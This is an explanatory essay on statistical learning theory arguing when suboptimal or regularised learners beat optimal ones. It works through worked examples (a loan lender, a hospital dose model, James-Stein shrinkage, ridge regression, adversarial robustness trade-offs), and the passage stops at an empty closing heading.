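# Why suboptimal learners can generalise better than optimal ones: the accuracy-robustness explanation and its limits

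## What does it mean for a learner to be optimal, and what is being claimed?

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is a rule that turns data into predictions or into an estimate of some unknown quantity. Linear regression and the procedure that trains a neural network are both learners. People usually compare learners by their prediction error on data like the data they learned from, and call the one with the smallest error optimal. But people mostly use learners on somewhat different data. A hospital, for example, fits a diagnostic model to last year's patients and uses it on next year's. After such a change, the optimal learner sometimes has a larger error than one that had looked worse.

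According to the accuracy-robustness explanation, an optimal learner gets part of its accuracy from regularities that hold only in training. A cruder learner is less accurate in training because it makes less use of these regularities, so it loses less accuracy when they no longer hold. Whether this explanation is right depends a good deal on what "optimal" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

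### A lender's problem

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and knows only whether each applicant has a steady income and what shoes they wear. The shoe example comes from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter in which a lender finds that applicants in Oxfords tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that half of all applicants default, that income correctly predicts the outcome for 80% of applicants and footwear for 90%, and that the errors of the two predictors are independent.

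A loss function puts a number on each miss. For a yes-or-no question the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The training distribution, P, is the probability distribution from which the past applicants and their outcomes came. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on new cases from a stated distribution:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here x stands for the inputs (income and shoes), y for the answer and ℓ for the loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the probability of a wrong classification (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*). The lender sees only a sample from P, and so can compute only the average loss over that sample, the empirical risk.

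In the most literal sense, an optimal learner is the one that fits the sample most closely, meaning it has the lowest empirical risk. This is easy to achieve and of little use on its own. For example, a rule that looks up each past applicant by name and repeats the recorded outcome makes no mistakes on the sample, but it cannot predict the outcome for a new applicant.

"Optimal" ordinarily means having the lowest risk on P, and the accuracy-robustness explanation uses the word in this sense. For the lender, the best rule uses shoes alone. Of all applicants, 4% have a steady income, wear sneakers and repay, while 9% have a steady income, wear sneakers and default. So when the two clues conflict, shoes are the better guide, and income never changes the prediction. This rule still has a risk of 10%, so an optimal rule can make mistakes. A rule is optimal only relative to the inputs available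 and the set of rules under consideration.

The remaining meaning uses a prior, a probability distribution over what the truth might be before any data arrive. A learner is Bayes-optimal if it has the lowest expected error when the truth is drawn from that prior. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a new town and wants to estimate the town's default rate. Experience in other towns gives a prior centred on 50%, with the same weight as 20 earlier loans of which 10 defaulted (a Beta(10, 10) distribution). Two of the first ten loans in the new town default, so the estimate that best fits the sample is 20%. The Bayes-optimal estimate under squared error is the posterior mean, the average of the possible rates weighted by their probability given the new data. Here it is (10 + 2)/(20 + 10), or 40%.

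Why the mean? For any estimate a of an unknown θ,

E[(θ − a)² | data] = Var(θ | data) + (E[θ | data] − a)²

The lender has no control over the variance term, and the other term is zero exactly when a is the posterior mean. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that train on many tasks and then work out a new one from a few examples: the predictor with the lowest expected error over the training tasks is again the posterior mean. (The similar-sounding "Bayes classifier" of the textbooks is something else. It is the classifier with the lowest risk on a known distribution, and no prior over possible truths enters into it.)

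A learner can be optimal in one of these senses and not in another. Ridge regression, for example, is linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, so it fits its sample less closely than ordinary least squares. But if the true coefficients come from a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, its predictions are Bayes-optimal. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty needed for this is larger when the data are noisier and smaller when the prior is more spread out.

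### How the data can change

Distribution shift means that the learner trains on one distribution, P, and is used on another, Q. Any joint distribution of inputs and answers splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), and the two main kinds of shift correspond to changes in these factors. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example of each. Moving between two platforms is covariate shift if the mix of posts differs, since a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both. Moving between two newspapers can be concept shift, since the same article can be local news for one and world news for the other. In label shift, a third kind, the share of each answer changes but the inputs that go with each answer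 do not, as when a disease becomes more common but keeps the same symptoms.

Researchers have never used these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected contradictory definitions of covariate shift, some requiring P(y | x) to stay fixed and one requiring it to change. Their own definition of concept shift requires the distribution of inputs to stay the same, and they set aside cases where both the inputs and P(y | x) change as rarer and, for now, impossible to solve. The lender could easily face such a case. In the textbook's story, applicants learn that the lender favours Oxfords, and soon everyone wears them without being any more likely to repay. The inputs have changed, and so has the relation between wearing Oxfords and repaying. It is simpler to call any change in P(y | x) concept shift, whether or not the distribution of inputs also changes.

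Which kind of shift is more common seems to depend on the data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations, and found that concept shift, a change in the relation between input and answer, was the most common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders, and contrasts it with images, where people label consistently and mostly the inputs change. We should therefore expect concept shift in data such as a table of loan applicants.

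### The claim

Let f be the available predictor with the lowest risk on P, so R_P(f) ≤ R_P(g) for every other available predictor g. The claim is that, if Q may be any distribution, this inequality implies nothing about whether f or g has the lower risk on Q. Some g with a higher risk than f on P may have a lower risk on Q.

The best predictor on the training distribution P can be the worst on another distribution. A thought experiment from Dive into Deep Learning shows this for yes-or-no questions. Keeping the inputs the same but flipping every answer, so that all the cats are now dogs, changes each predictor's risk from R to 1 − R and so reverses their ranking. The training data contain no sign of this change, which is why the chapter concludes that robust learning is impossible without some assumption linking the two distributions.

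The lender's rules show how much turns on the choice of Q. Each entry is a risk:

| Rule | Training distribution | Footwear falls to 85% reliable | Everyone wears Oxfords | Every answer flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go by footwear | 10% | 15% | 50% | 90% |
| Go by income | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Approve everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The optimal rule still does best if footwear becomes slightly less reliable. It does worse than the income rule only once footwear is right for fewer than 80% of applicants. In the flipped world, the rule that ignores the applicant entirely does best, but that is little reason to use it.

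This is only a claim about what is possible, and it is easy to establish, because for almost any bad predictor someone can construct a Q on which it does better than the optimal one. An explanation of why suboptimal learners generalise better also has to specify which g does better, on which Q, and how often. The description of g can't depend on having seen Q, because among many inferior predictors one will often win by luck. Q has to be a change that happens, or at least one that somebody has reason to fear. The frequency matters because the optimal learner could still win nearly all the time despite a few striking reversals.

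Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a definite answer to "which Q" by considering every distribution within a fixed statistical distance of P and choosing the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk across them. This guarantees performance in the worst case among those distributions. They note that for other shifts, the method is not guaranteed in general to outperform ordinary average-loss training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) instead scores learners by their loss on one specific target distribution, on the grounds that loss on the training distribution is a poor guide once the data shift.

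Restricting Q can also rescue the optimal learner. Suppose the shift is pure covariate shift and the set of predictors includes the true relation between input and answer. The true relation gives the lowest expected loss at every single input, so it stays the best whatever the mix of inputs. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a version of this for finite samples. Maximum likelihood is the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In their setting, applied to n training examples with no adjustment for the shift, its excess risk on the target is of order

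Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

The Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how precisely the training and target data determine the parameters, so the bound is large when the target depends on parameters that the training data barely constrain. No other method does better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. This counts strongly against the idea that shift by itself favours suboptimal learners, although another method could still do better on a particular problem. The guarantee also fails under misspecification, where the truth lies outside the set of predictors. For example, the straight line that best fits one part of a curve can fit the next part badly.

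### Sampling error, a changed distribution, a wrong prior

A "worse" learner can do better for reasons other than a changed distribution, and the new branch shows two of them. One is sampling error, which the bias-variance decomposition describes. If the town's true default rate is 50%, the raw frequency in ten loans has a root-mean-square error of about 16 percentage points, while the posterior mean has an error of about 5. The posterior mean fits the sample less closely but is more accurate, even though the distribution hasn't changed, because ten loans give a noisy estimate and pulling it towards 50% reduces the noise. With ten thousand loans, this advantage would almost disappear.

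If the true rate is instead 20%, which is very improbable under the lender's prior, the raw frequency misses by about 13 points and the posterior mean by about 20. The Bayes-optimal estimator does worse here because the prior was wrong for this town. More loans would also correct this, unless the prior ruled out the true rate.

The footwear rule fails for a different reason, which is that Q differs from P. Unlimited data from P would not fix this. A lender with a million past applicants would choose the rule with even more confidence, and would lose just as badly once everyone owned Oxfords. The accuracy-robustness explanation is about this kind of failure, so if a suboptimal learner's advantage would disappear with more training data, that advantage is not evidence for the explanation.

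A changed distribution and a wrong prior can coincide, however. When a model trains on many tasks, the distribution of those tasks acts as its prior, so new kinds of task involve both. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports an example in which transformers, the neural networks behind language models, trained on regression problems from a restricted range. Outside that range, they did better than the estimator that is Bayes-optimal for the training range. The paper attributes this directly to the transformers' failure to fit the optimal solution.

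### A small drop is not a good result

Robustness is how little a predictor's performance falls over a stated set of shifts. A predictor can be robust and still inaccurate. The rule that approves everyone is perfectly robust to the change of shoes because it is wrong half the time both before and after.

Real benchmarks contain predictors of this kind. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict where road users will move next, including a deliberately naive one with no map and no information about other traffic. When the test moved to more safety-critical scenes, the naive model's error (a distance in metres plus a penalty for misplaced confidence) rose by 2.9%, from 11.48 to 11.81. The error of Wayformer, a much stronger model, rose by 9.8%, from 2.59 to 2.85, but was still only about a quarter of the naive model's.

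The claim about f and g concerns risk on Q, not the size of the rise, and simple algebra connects the two:

R_Q(f) − R_Q(g) = (rise in f's risk − rise in g's risk) − (R_P(g) − R_P(f))

The suboptimal predictor does better after the shift only if its advantage in robustness exceeds its initial disadvantage in accuracy. With the Oxfords, the income rule started 10 points worse, but its risk rose by 40 points less, so it ended 30 points better. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical pair of models with the opposite result. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the other's from 90% to 76%. Taori, Dave and colleagues call the first model more robust because its accuracy falls by 9 points less, but it started 10 points behind, so it is still one point less accurate after the shift.

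Their experiments showed something similar on a much larger scale. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, a group of image classifiers trained to withstand tiny, deliberate pixel changes scored on average 6.7 points higher than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But the classifiers in this group built on ResNet-50, a standard network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without the special training.

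## Can a biased learner win when the data do not change?

Yes, and statisticians have known this since the 1950s. A learner is biased if its estimates, averaged over all the training samples it might have received, differ from the truth. The lender's posterior mean was biased because it leaned towards a default rate of 50% even in towns where the true rate was lower. A biased learner can still have a smaller expected error than an unbiased one, because noise in the sample affects its estimates less.

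### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a learner has to predict the price of a house of a given size and location. Houses that match this description sell for different prices y, with mean μ. The learner's prediction ŷ also varies, because it depends on which sample the learner happened to train on. Let m be the average prediction over all samples of the same size from the training distribution. The error then has three parts:

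y − ŷ = (y − μ) + (μ − m) + (m − ŷ)

Now square both sides and average over new sales and over training samples. The part in the middle is a constant. The other two each average zero and are independent of each other, so all the cross terms vanish:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = E[(y − μ)²] + (μ − m)² + E[(ŷ − m)²]

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Averaging over houses as well gives the decomposition for the whole distribution. No learner can reduce the noise with these inputs, so learners differ only in squared bias and variance.

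Heskes (2025) writes in *Bias-variance decompositions* that the average over predictions can cover different training sets, different random starting points for training, or both. Bias and variance therefore describe a training procedure rather than a single trained model, which just has an error.

### Halving an estimate

Suppose an instrument measures an unknown quantity θ, and its reading X is unbiased with variance 1. Multiplying the reading by a constant c gives an estimate with bias (c − 1)θ and variance c², so its expected squared error, or risk, is

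(1 − c)²θ² + c²

With c = ½, the risk is 0.25 + 0.25θ², while the raw reading has a risk of 1 for every θ. Halving the reading gives a lower risk if θ is between about −1.73 and 1.73, and a higher risk outside that range. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best multiplier, θ²/(θ² + 1), which is also the risk at that multiplier.

| True value θ | Risk of the raw reading | Risk of half the reading | Best multiplier, and its risk |
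| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Some shrinkage always helps, but the right amount depends on θ, which is what we are trying to estimate. With a prior, we can choose the amount without knowing θ. If θ comes from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance A, the Bayes-optimal multiplier is A/(A + 1), which is the earlier formula with θ² replaced by its average. Without a prior, when the errors are bell-shaped, any estimate with a lower risk than the raw reading for some values of θ has a higher risk for others.

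### Three or more quantities at once

With three or more quantities, this is no longer true. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, gave the first proof, and James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, followed in 1961 with an explicit formula. Let X be a list of p independent readings of p unknown quantities θ, each with a bell-shaped error of variance 1, and let |X|² be the sum of the squared readings. The usual estimate is X itself, which has a total risk of p. It is optimal in the sense that no other unbiased estimate has a lower risk for any θ. The James-Stein estimate is

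(1 − (p − 2)/|X|²) X

When p is at least 3, this estimator has a lower total risk than X for every θ, even if the quantities are unrelated.

The reason is that several readings together contain information about the best common multiplier, which is |θ|²/(|θ|² + p), or 1 − p/(|θ|² + p). On average, the noise adds 1 to each squared reading, so |X|² averages |θ|² + p. This makes 1 − p/|X|² a natural guess at the best multiplier. The James-Stein formula is the same except that it uses p − 2 in place of p.

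The proof is short if we use Stein's identity, which *Shrinkage Estimation of the Frechet Mean in Lie groups* (2020) states as follows. If X is bell-shaped around μ with variance σ², then E[f(X)(X − μ)] = σ²E[f′(X)] for suitable functions f. Take the estimate (1 − b/|X|²)X for some constant b. Expanding its squared error and applying the identity to the cross term gives a risk of

p − (2b(p − 2) − b²) E[1/|X|²]

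The bracket is largest at b = p − 2, where it equals (p − 2)², so the risk is below p for every θ. If all the true values are zero, the risk is 2, whereas ten raw readings have a risk of 10. The advantage shrinks as the true values move away from zero. James and Stein also point out that other estimates beat theirs for every θ. For example, their multiplier is negative when |X|² is less than p − 2, and replacing it with zero lowers the risk.

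In the standard illustration, Efron and Morris (1977) took the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players and shrank each towards the group average. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* has a version with partly artificial data, in which the task is to predict each player's average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 90 times at bat. Using the early averages as predictions gave a total squared error of 0.0425. Moving each about two thirds of the way to the group average cut this to 0.0218. Even predicting the group average for every player gave 0.0266.

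A player's ability might change during a season, so the chapter also includes a simulation of a thousand early seasons with each player's true average held fixed. Shrinkage still cut the total squared error, from 0.0384 to 0.0235, so its advantage does not depend on abilities changing. But the James-Stein guarantee covers only the total error, and estimates got worse for four of the 18 players, the two best hitters and the two worst. Roberto Clemente, the best hitter, had a true average of 0.346, and all thousand of his shrunken estimates were too low.

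### Ridge regression and early stopping

Ridge regression applies the same idea to the coefficients of a linear model. Given n examples, with inputs in a matrix X and answers in a vector y, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/n)|y − Xβ|² + λ|β|²

and the solution is

β̂ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. To see what the penalty does, choose axes along which the training inputs are uncorrelated, and let s be the average squared input along one of them. Ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient on that axis by s/(s + λ), so it shrinks the coefficients most where the inputs vary least and the data say least about the answer. If the true coefficient on the axis is b and the noise variance is σ², the risk for that coefficient is

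b²λ²/(s + λ)² + (σ²/n) · s/(s + λ)²

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. For a small penalty, the squared bias grows with λ² while the variance falls in proportion to λ, so a small enough penalty always reduces the risk. How small it must be again depends on the unknown coefficients.

For this reason ridge regression has no guarantee like the James-Stein one, and the textbook chapter says there is no foolproof way to choose the penalty. In the chapter's example, a study of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, a modest penalty cut the standard error of one cholesterol coefficient from 416 to 44. But the chapter's estimates suggest that the added bias nearly cancelled the gain when predicting how the disease progressed.

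Early stopping has a similar effect without a penalty. Gradient descent changes the coefficients in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. If the coefficients start at zero and training stops after time t, they cover only part of the distance to the least-squares solution. As the steps become very small, the fraction covered along an axis approaches 1 − exp(−ts). For ts = 1 this fraction is 0.63, compared with 0.5 for ridge with λ = 1/t. For ts = 0.1 the two are almost the same, at 0.095 and 0.091.

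Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that with this matching of λ to t, the risk of early stopping in estimating the coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, showed that when the true relation is linear and the two methods are comparably regularised, the excess risk of early-stopped gradient descent is never more than a constant multiple of that of ridge. On some problems, even with the best possible penalty, ridge has a larger excess risk by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size.

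*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) seems to favour the penalty instead, finding that the best penalty can be nearly statistically efficient where the best stopping time cannot. This is probably compatible with the result of Wu and colleagues, because they ignore constant factors and a loss of efficiency can be a constant factor.

### Models that fit their data exactly

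The classical advice was to choose a medium-sized model. Very small models have high bias and very large ones have high variance, so the error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases. On this view, a model that fits noisy training data exactly should predict badly.

Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the predictor is then correct almost everywhere even though it passes through every noisy training point. In a related finding called double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

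These findings undermine the assumption that a larger model must have a larger variance, though they are consistent with the algebra of bias and variance. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls "trade-off" a misnomer because some models have both low bias and low variance. One of his examples is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that rises steeply with the order of each term. It can fit pure noise exactly, but it uses the high-order terms only when the low-order ones cannot fit the data, so on simple data it stays close to a simple curve. Wilson calls this kind of preference, which favours some solutions without ruling any out, a soft inductive bias.

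The second descent has a similar explanation, which is easiest to follow in linear regression. When there are as many coefficients as examples, typically only one choice of coefficients fits the data exactly, and it has to fit the noise even if that requires very large coefficients. With more coefficients than examples, infinitely many choices fit exactly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares, so it is implicitly biased toward small coefficients. Adding coefficients widens the range of solutions available to this bias. The forum post *Inductive biases stick around* even attributes all the improvement beyond the peak to biases of this kind.

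Wilson also argues that an old theorem covers these cases. Give each possible predictor h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

where R is the risk on the training distribution, R̂ is the empirical risk and Δ is the range of the loss. The number of parameters doesn't appear. With 50,000 examples, 0-or-1 loss and δ = 5%, a predictor with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has a true error at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error, however many parameters it has. Wilson reports that a bound of this family limits the error of one image classifier with millions of parameters to 16.6%. The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it gives no protection against shift.

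Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov reach much the same conclusion using a Bayesian account. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn’t* explains it with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Both "add 4 each time" and a cubic equation fit these numbers perfectly, but the cubic spreads its prior probability over many more possible sequences and so gives less to this one. Polson and Sokolov deal mainly with simpler models than the networks in which double descent has attracted most attention.

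It is also unclear how much double descent matters in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it is not expected with ordinary precautions such as early stopping, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. The paper adds that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity. Either way, when the large model wins, it wins on new data from the training distribution.

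### When the loss only counts mistakes

Whether error can be split cleanly into noise, bias and variance depends on the loss function. Heskes proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only one family allows this split. That family includes squared error and, up to a term that does not depend on the prediction, cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Absolute error and the 0-or-1 loss have no such split.

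Suppose an applicant is certain to default, and a learner predicts repayment with 60% of possible training samples and default with the other 40%. Its risk for this applicant is 0.6. Its most common prediction, repayment, is wrong, so its bias under 0-or-1 loss is 1. It departs from that prediction 40% of the time, so its variance is 0.4. Bias and variance add up to 1.4, more than twice the actual risk. A regularised learner that predicted repayment every time would have no variance but a risk of 1. For classifiers, then, reducing variance lowers risk where the most common prediction is right and raises it where that prediction is wrong.

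### What more data would do

The average of n independent readings of θ has variance 1/n, so halving that average gives a risk of 0.25θ² + 0.25/n. If θ is 1, halving has a lower risk than the plain average with one or two readings, the same risk with three, and a higher risk with more. With ten readings, the risk is 0.275 for halving and 0.1 for the plain average. The best multiplier becomes θ²/(θ² + 1/n), which approaches 1 as n grows.

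Ridge regression behaves in the same way. For p coefficients drawn from a prior centred on zero, with an expected total squared size of r², Ali and colleagues give the best penalty as σ²p/(r²n), where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. With ten times the data, the best penalty is a tenth as large. Shrinkage helps here because the data are limited, even though the distribution does not change.

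A well-chosen ridge penalty lowers the expected error on new cases from the training distribution, so ridge regression is more accurate there than ordinary least squares and gives up no accuracy for robustness. It may also do better after a shift, as may a simple rule of thumb that does better on small samples, but better performance on unshifted data is no evidence of that. To show a trade-off, researchers must test both learners on fresh data from the training distribution as well as on shifted data, and find that the learner that is more accurate after the shift was less accurate before it.

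## How can exploiting every pattern in the training data backfire?

The lender's best rule failed because it relied entirely on footwear. When the answer is a quantity rather than a yes or no, a learner can combine its clues and give an unreliable one more or less weight. An example that can be solved exactly shows how much error each weighting produces when the clue fails, and how large the change must be before an initially less accurate predictor does better.

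### Severity and dose

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how severe each patient's illness is. Severity, Y, is the sum of a known cause C, such as exposure to a toxin, and everything else, N:

Y = C + N

The records also contain S, the dose of a drug that doctors chose after examining the patient:

S = aY + M

Here M is noise, and a describes how strongly the doctors respond to severity. C, N and M are independent, with bell-shaped distributions of variance 1, and every quantity is measured as a difference from its average. In training, a = 1. At a second hospital the dose doesn't depend on severity, so a = 0. At a third, doctors give the sickest patients less because they fear side effects, so a = −1.

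S is a spurious feature, an input that predicts the answer in training through a relation that can break elsewhere. The relation exists because the doctors noticed things about the patient that C leaves out, but it depends on how one hospital prescribes.

Consider predictions of the form C + b(S − C), where b is the weight on the dose. Substituting for Y and S, the error is

(1 − ab)N − b(a − 1)C − bM

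and because the three parts are independent with variance 1, the risk under squared error is

(1 − ab)² + b²(a − 1)² + b²

In training this is (1 − b)² + b², which is lowest at b = 0.5. The optimal prediction is therefore the plain average of C and S, and no other function of the two inputs does better in training.

| Weight on the dose | Training (a = 1) | Dose unrelated to severity (a = 0) | Sicker patients get less (a = −1) |
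| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = 0.5 (optimal in training) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| b = 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| b = 0 (ignore the dose) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the weight on the dose raises the training risk by 0.125 but lowers the risk by 0.375 at the second hospital and by 1.625 at the third. These risks involve no sampling error, so more records from the first hospital would not change them.

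The optimal predictor still does best when the shift is mild, though. It beats the predictor that ignores the dose whenever a is between about 0.38 and 2.62, and it beats the compromise, b = 0.25, whenever a is between about 0.57 and 1.77. For example, it remains the best of the three if doctors elsewhere respond to severity only 60% as strongly.

The dose is also as informative at the third hospital as at the first. A learner trained there would predict ½C − ½S and again have a risk of 0.5. The harm comes from using the old weight where the relation has reversed.

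### Giving up the wrong input

Suppose a learner drops C instead and predicts from the dose alone. The best such rule in training is ⅔S, with a risk of about 0.67. Its risk rises to 2.44 when a = 0 and 6 when a = −1. It does worse than the optimal predictor for every value of a, so being suboptimal in training gives it no protection when a changes. It also does better in training than the rule that uses C alone, so if we chose between these two suboptimal rules by training risk, we would choose the wrong one.

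General-purpose regularisation can go wrong in the same way. Ridge regression with a penalty of λ = 1 on this problem gives roughly 0.29C + 0.43S, whereas the optimal weights were 0.5 and 0.5. Most of the reduction falls on the reliable input, because the dose varies more and ridge therefore shrinks its weight less. The resulting risks are 0.59, 1.69 and 3.53, each slightly higher than the optimal predictor's. Accepting a higher training risk helps only if the learner relies less on the unreliable input, and the first hospital's records don't show which input that is.

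*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) shows a similar effect in a trained neural network. Its artificial data are points in a plane arranged like a windmill. One hidden yes-or-no variable, A, determines which blade a point lies on, and another, B, determines its distance from the centre. In 39,600 of the 40,000 training examples B equals A, and in the other 400 the experimenters set B at random. Because the blades are twisted, the boundary between the values of B is much simpler than the one for A. A network trained to predict A can get nearly all the training examples right by using the distance.

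The network predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on data where B equals A, and with 58.56% accuracy where B is random. The second figure is no better than always guessing A's more common value, which is right 60% of the time. When Sreekumar and Boddeti gave the two kinds of training data equal weight, accuracy fell to 93.24% on the ordinary data and rose to 68.65% on the altered data. This ten-point gain after the shift depended on having examples of the shift in the training data and giving them enough weight. A point's position determines A completely, so in principle a predictor could be nearly perfect on both kinds of data. The dose example has no such predictor, because the only one with a training risk of 0.5 is the average of C and S.

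### Many weak clues

Inputs that are almost useless individually can cause the same trouble together. This idea underlies a theorem about classifiers in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

Let the answer y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and equals −y otherwise. The other d inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these weak inputs has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Their average, however, has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to use the weak inputs.

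Now suppose an adversary who knows y can change every input by up to 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak input moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. Changing x₁ from +1 or −1 by 0.06 doesn't change its sign, so a rule that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the adversary may change each input by 2η or more, then its accuracy under attack is at most

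δ · p/(1 − p)

When p = 95%, the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 76% accuracy under attack. That limit falls to 19% at 99% ordinary accuracy, and to 1.9% at 99.9%.

The proof uses only the attack just described. After the attack, the weak inputs indicate the opposite answer, meaning that they have exactly the distribution that normally goes with it. In general, x₁ and the weak inputs indicate either the same answer or different ones. For any classifier, let u be the probability that it rejects the shared answer when they agree, and v the probability that it gives x₁'s answer when they disagree, each averaged over the two values of y.

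1. In ordinary data the weak inputs always indicate the right answer, and x₁ does so with probability p. The classifier errs if it rejects a shared answer or sides with x₁ in a disagreement, so its error is pu + (1 − p)v, and by assumption this is at most δ.
2. Under attack the weak inputs always indicate the wrong answer. The classifier is right if it rejects a shared answer, which is now wrong, or sides with x₁ in a disagreement. Its accuracy is (1 − p)u + pv.
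3. Since p is at least ½, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p). The accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times pu + (1 − p)v, and so at most δ · p/(1 − p).

Siding with x₁ in a disagreement is wrong on ordinary data but right under attack. Disagreements occur in 5% of ordinary cases and 95% of attacked ones, which gives the factor of 19.

The argument doesn't depend on sample size, so more data would not help. It also has the same structure as the hospital example. The input x₁ corresponds to the known cause, the average of the weak inputs corresponds to the dose, and the attack corresponds to changing a from 1 to −1.

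Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training leads to this problem. If the weak inputs are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 97.5%, a standard linear classifier trained on unlimited data is over 99% accurate without an attack but under 1% accurate when attacked. Adversarial training avoids this by repeatedly finding the most damaging permitted change to each training input and training on the changed version. In this setting it gives the weak inputs no weight, so accuracy is p with or without an attack.

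Their experiments with images show a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network was 92.20% accurate, but 0.00% accurate when an adversary could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy to 79.57% and raised accuracy under attack to 41.93%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training against fairly small changes raised accuracy under attack from 29.45% to 95.05% without reducing ordinary accuracy, which was 99.36% with it and 99.31% without it. The loss of ordinary accuracy evidently depends on the task and on how much the adversary may change.

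### An adversary and a new hospital

Adversarial changes are mathematically similar to natural shifts, but they are chosen to cause mistakes. An adversary picks a separate change for every input, knowing the right answer and usually the classifier as well, whereas a natural shift is a new distribution that doesn't depend on the classifier.

In the theorem's own setting, random and coordinated changes have very different effects. If each of the 10,000 weak inputs moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the changes nearly cancel in the average, and its accuracy falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If they all move by the same amount in the wrong direction, they ruin its accuracy. This could occur naturally only if one cause moved all the weak inputs together. A hospital's new scanner can do that, for instance, but such a shift is much less likely than random noise.

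Natural shifts can also be far larger than the changes an adversary is allowed to make, and protection against small changes needn't help with them. In Taori and colleagues' video-frame test, for example, adversarially trained versions of a standard network were less accurate than the ordinary one.

Adversarial training can increase a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a simplified version in which they train a classifier, use it to perturb the training data, and train a second classifier on the result. One input in their model always goes with the answer, and another goes with it only in most of the training cases, as a watery background goes with water birds in a well-known set of photographs. If the background is easier to tell apart than the bird, a fixed amount of perturbation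 can obscure the bird's features and leave the background recognisable, so training on perturbed data favours the background. However, they also found that with moderately skewed data, limiting the change to each input separately often reduced reliance on the spurious feature. The same was true of highly skewed data when the reliable feature was the easier one to learn.

The theorem is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence about how a model performs on new data that nobody has tampered with.

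### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

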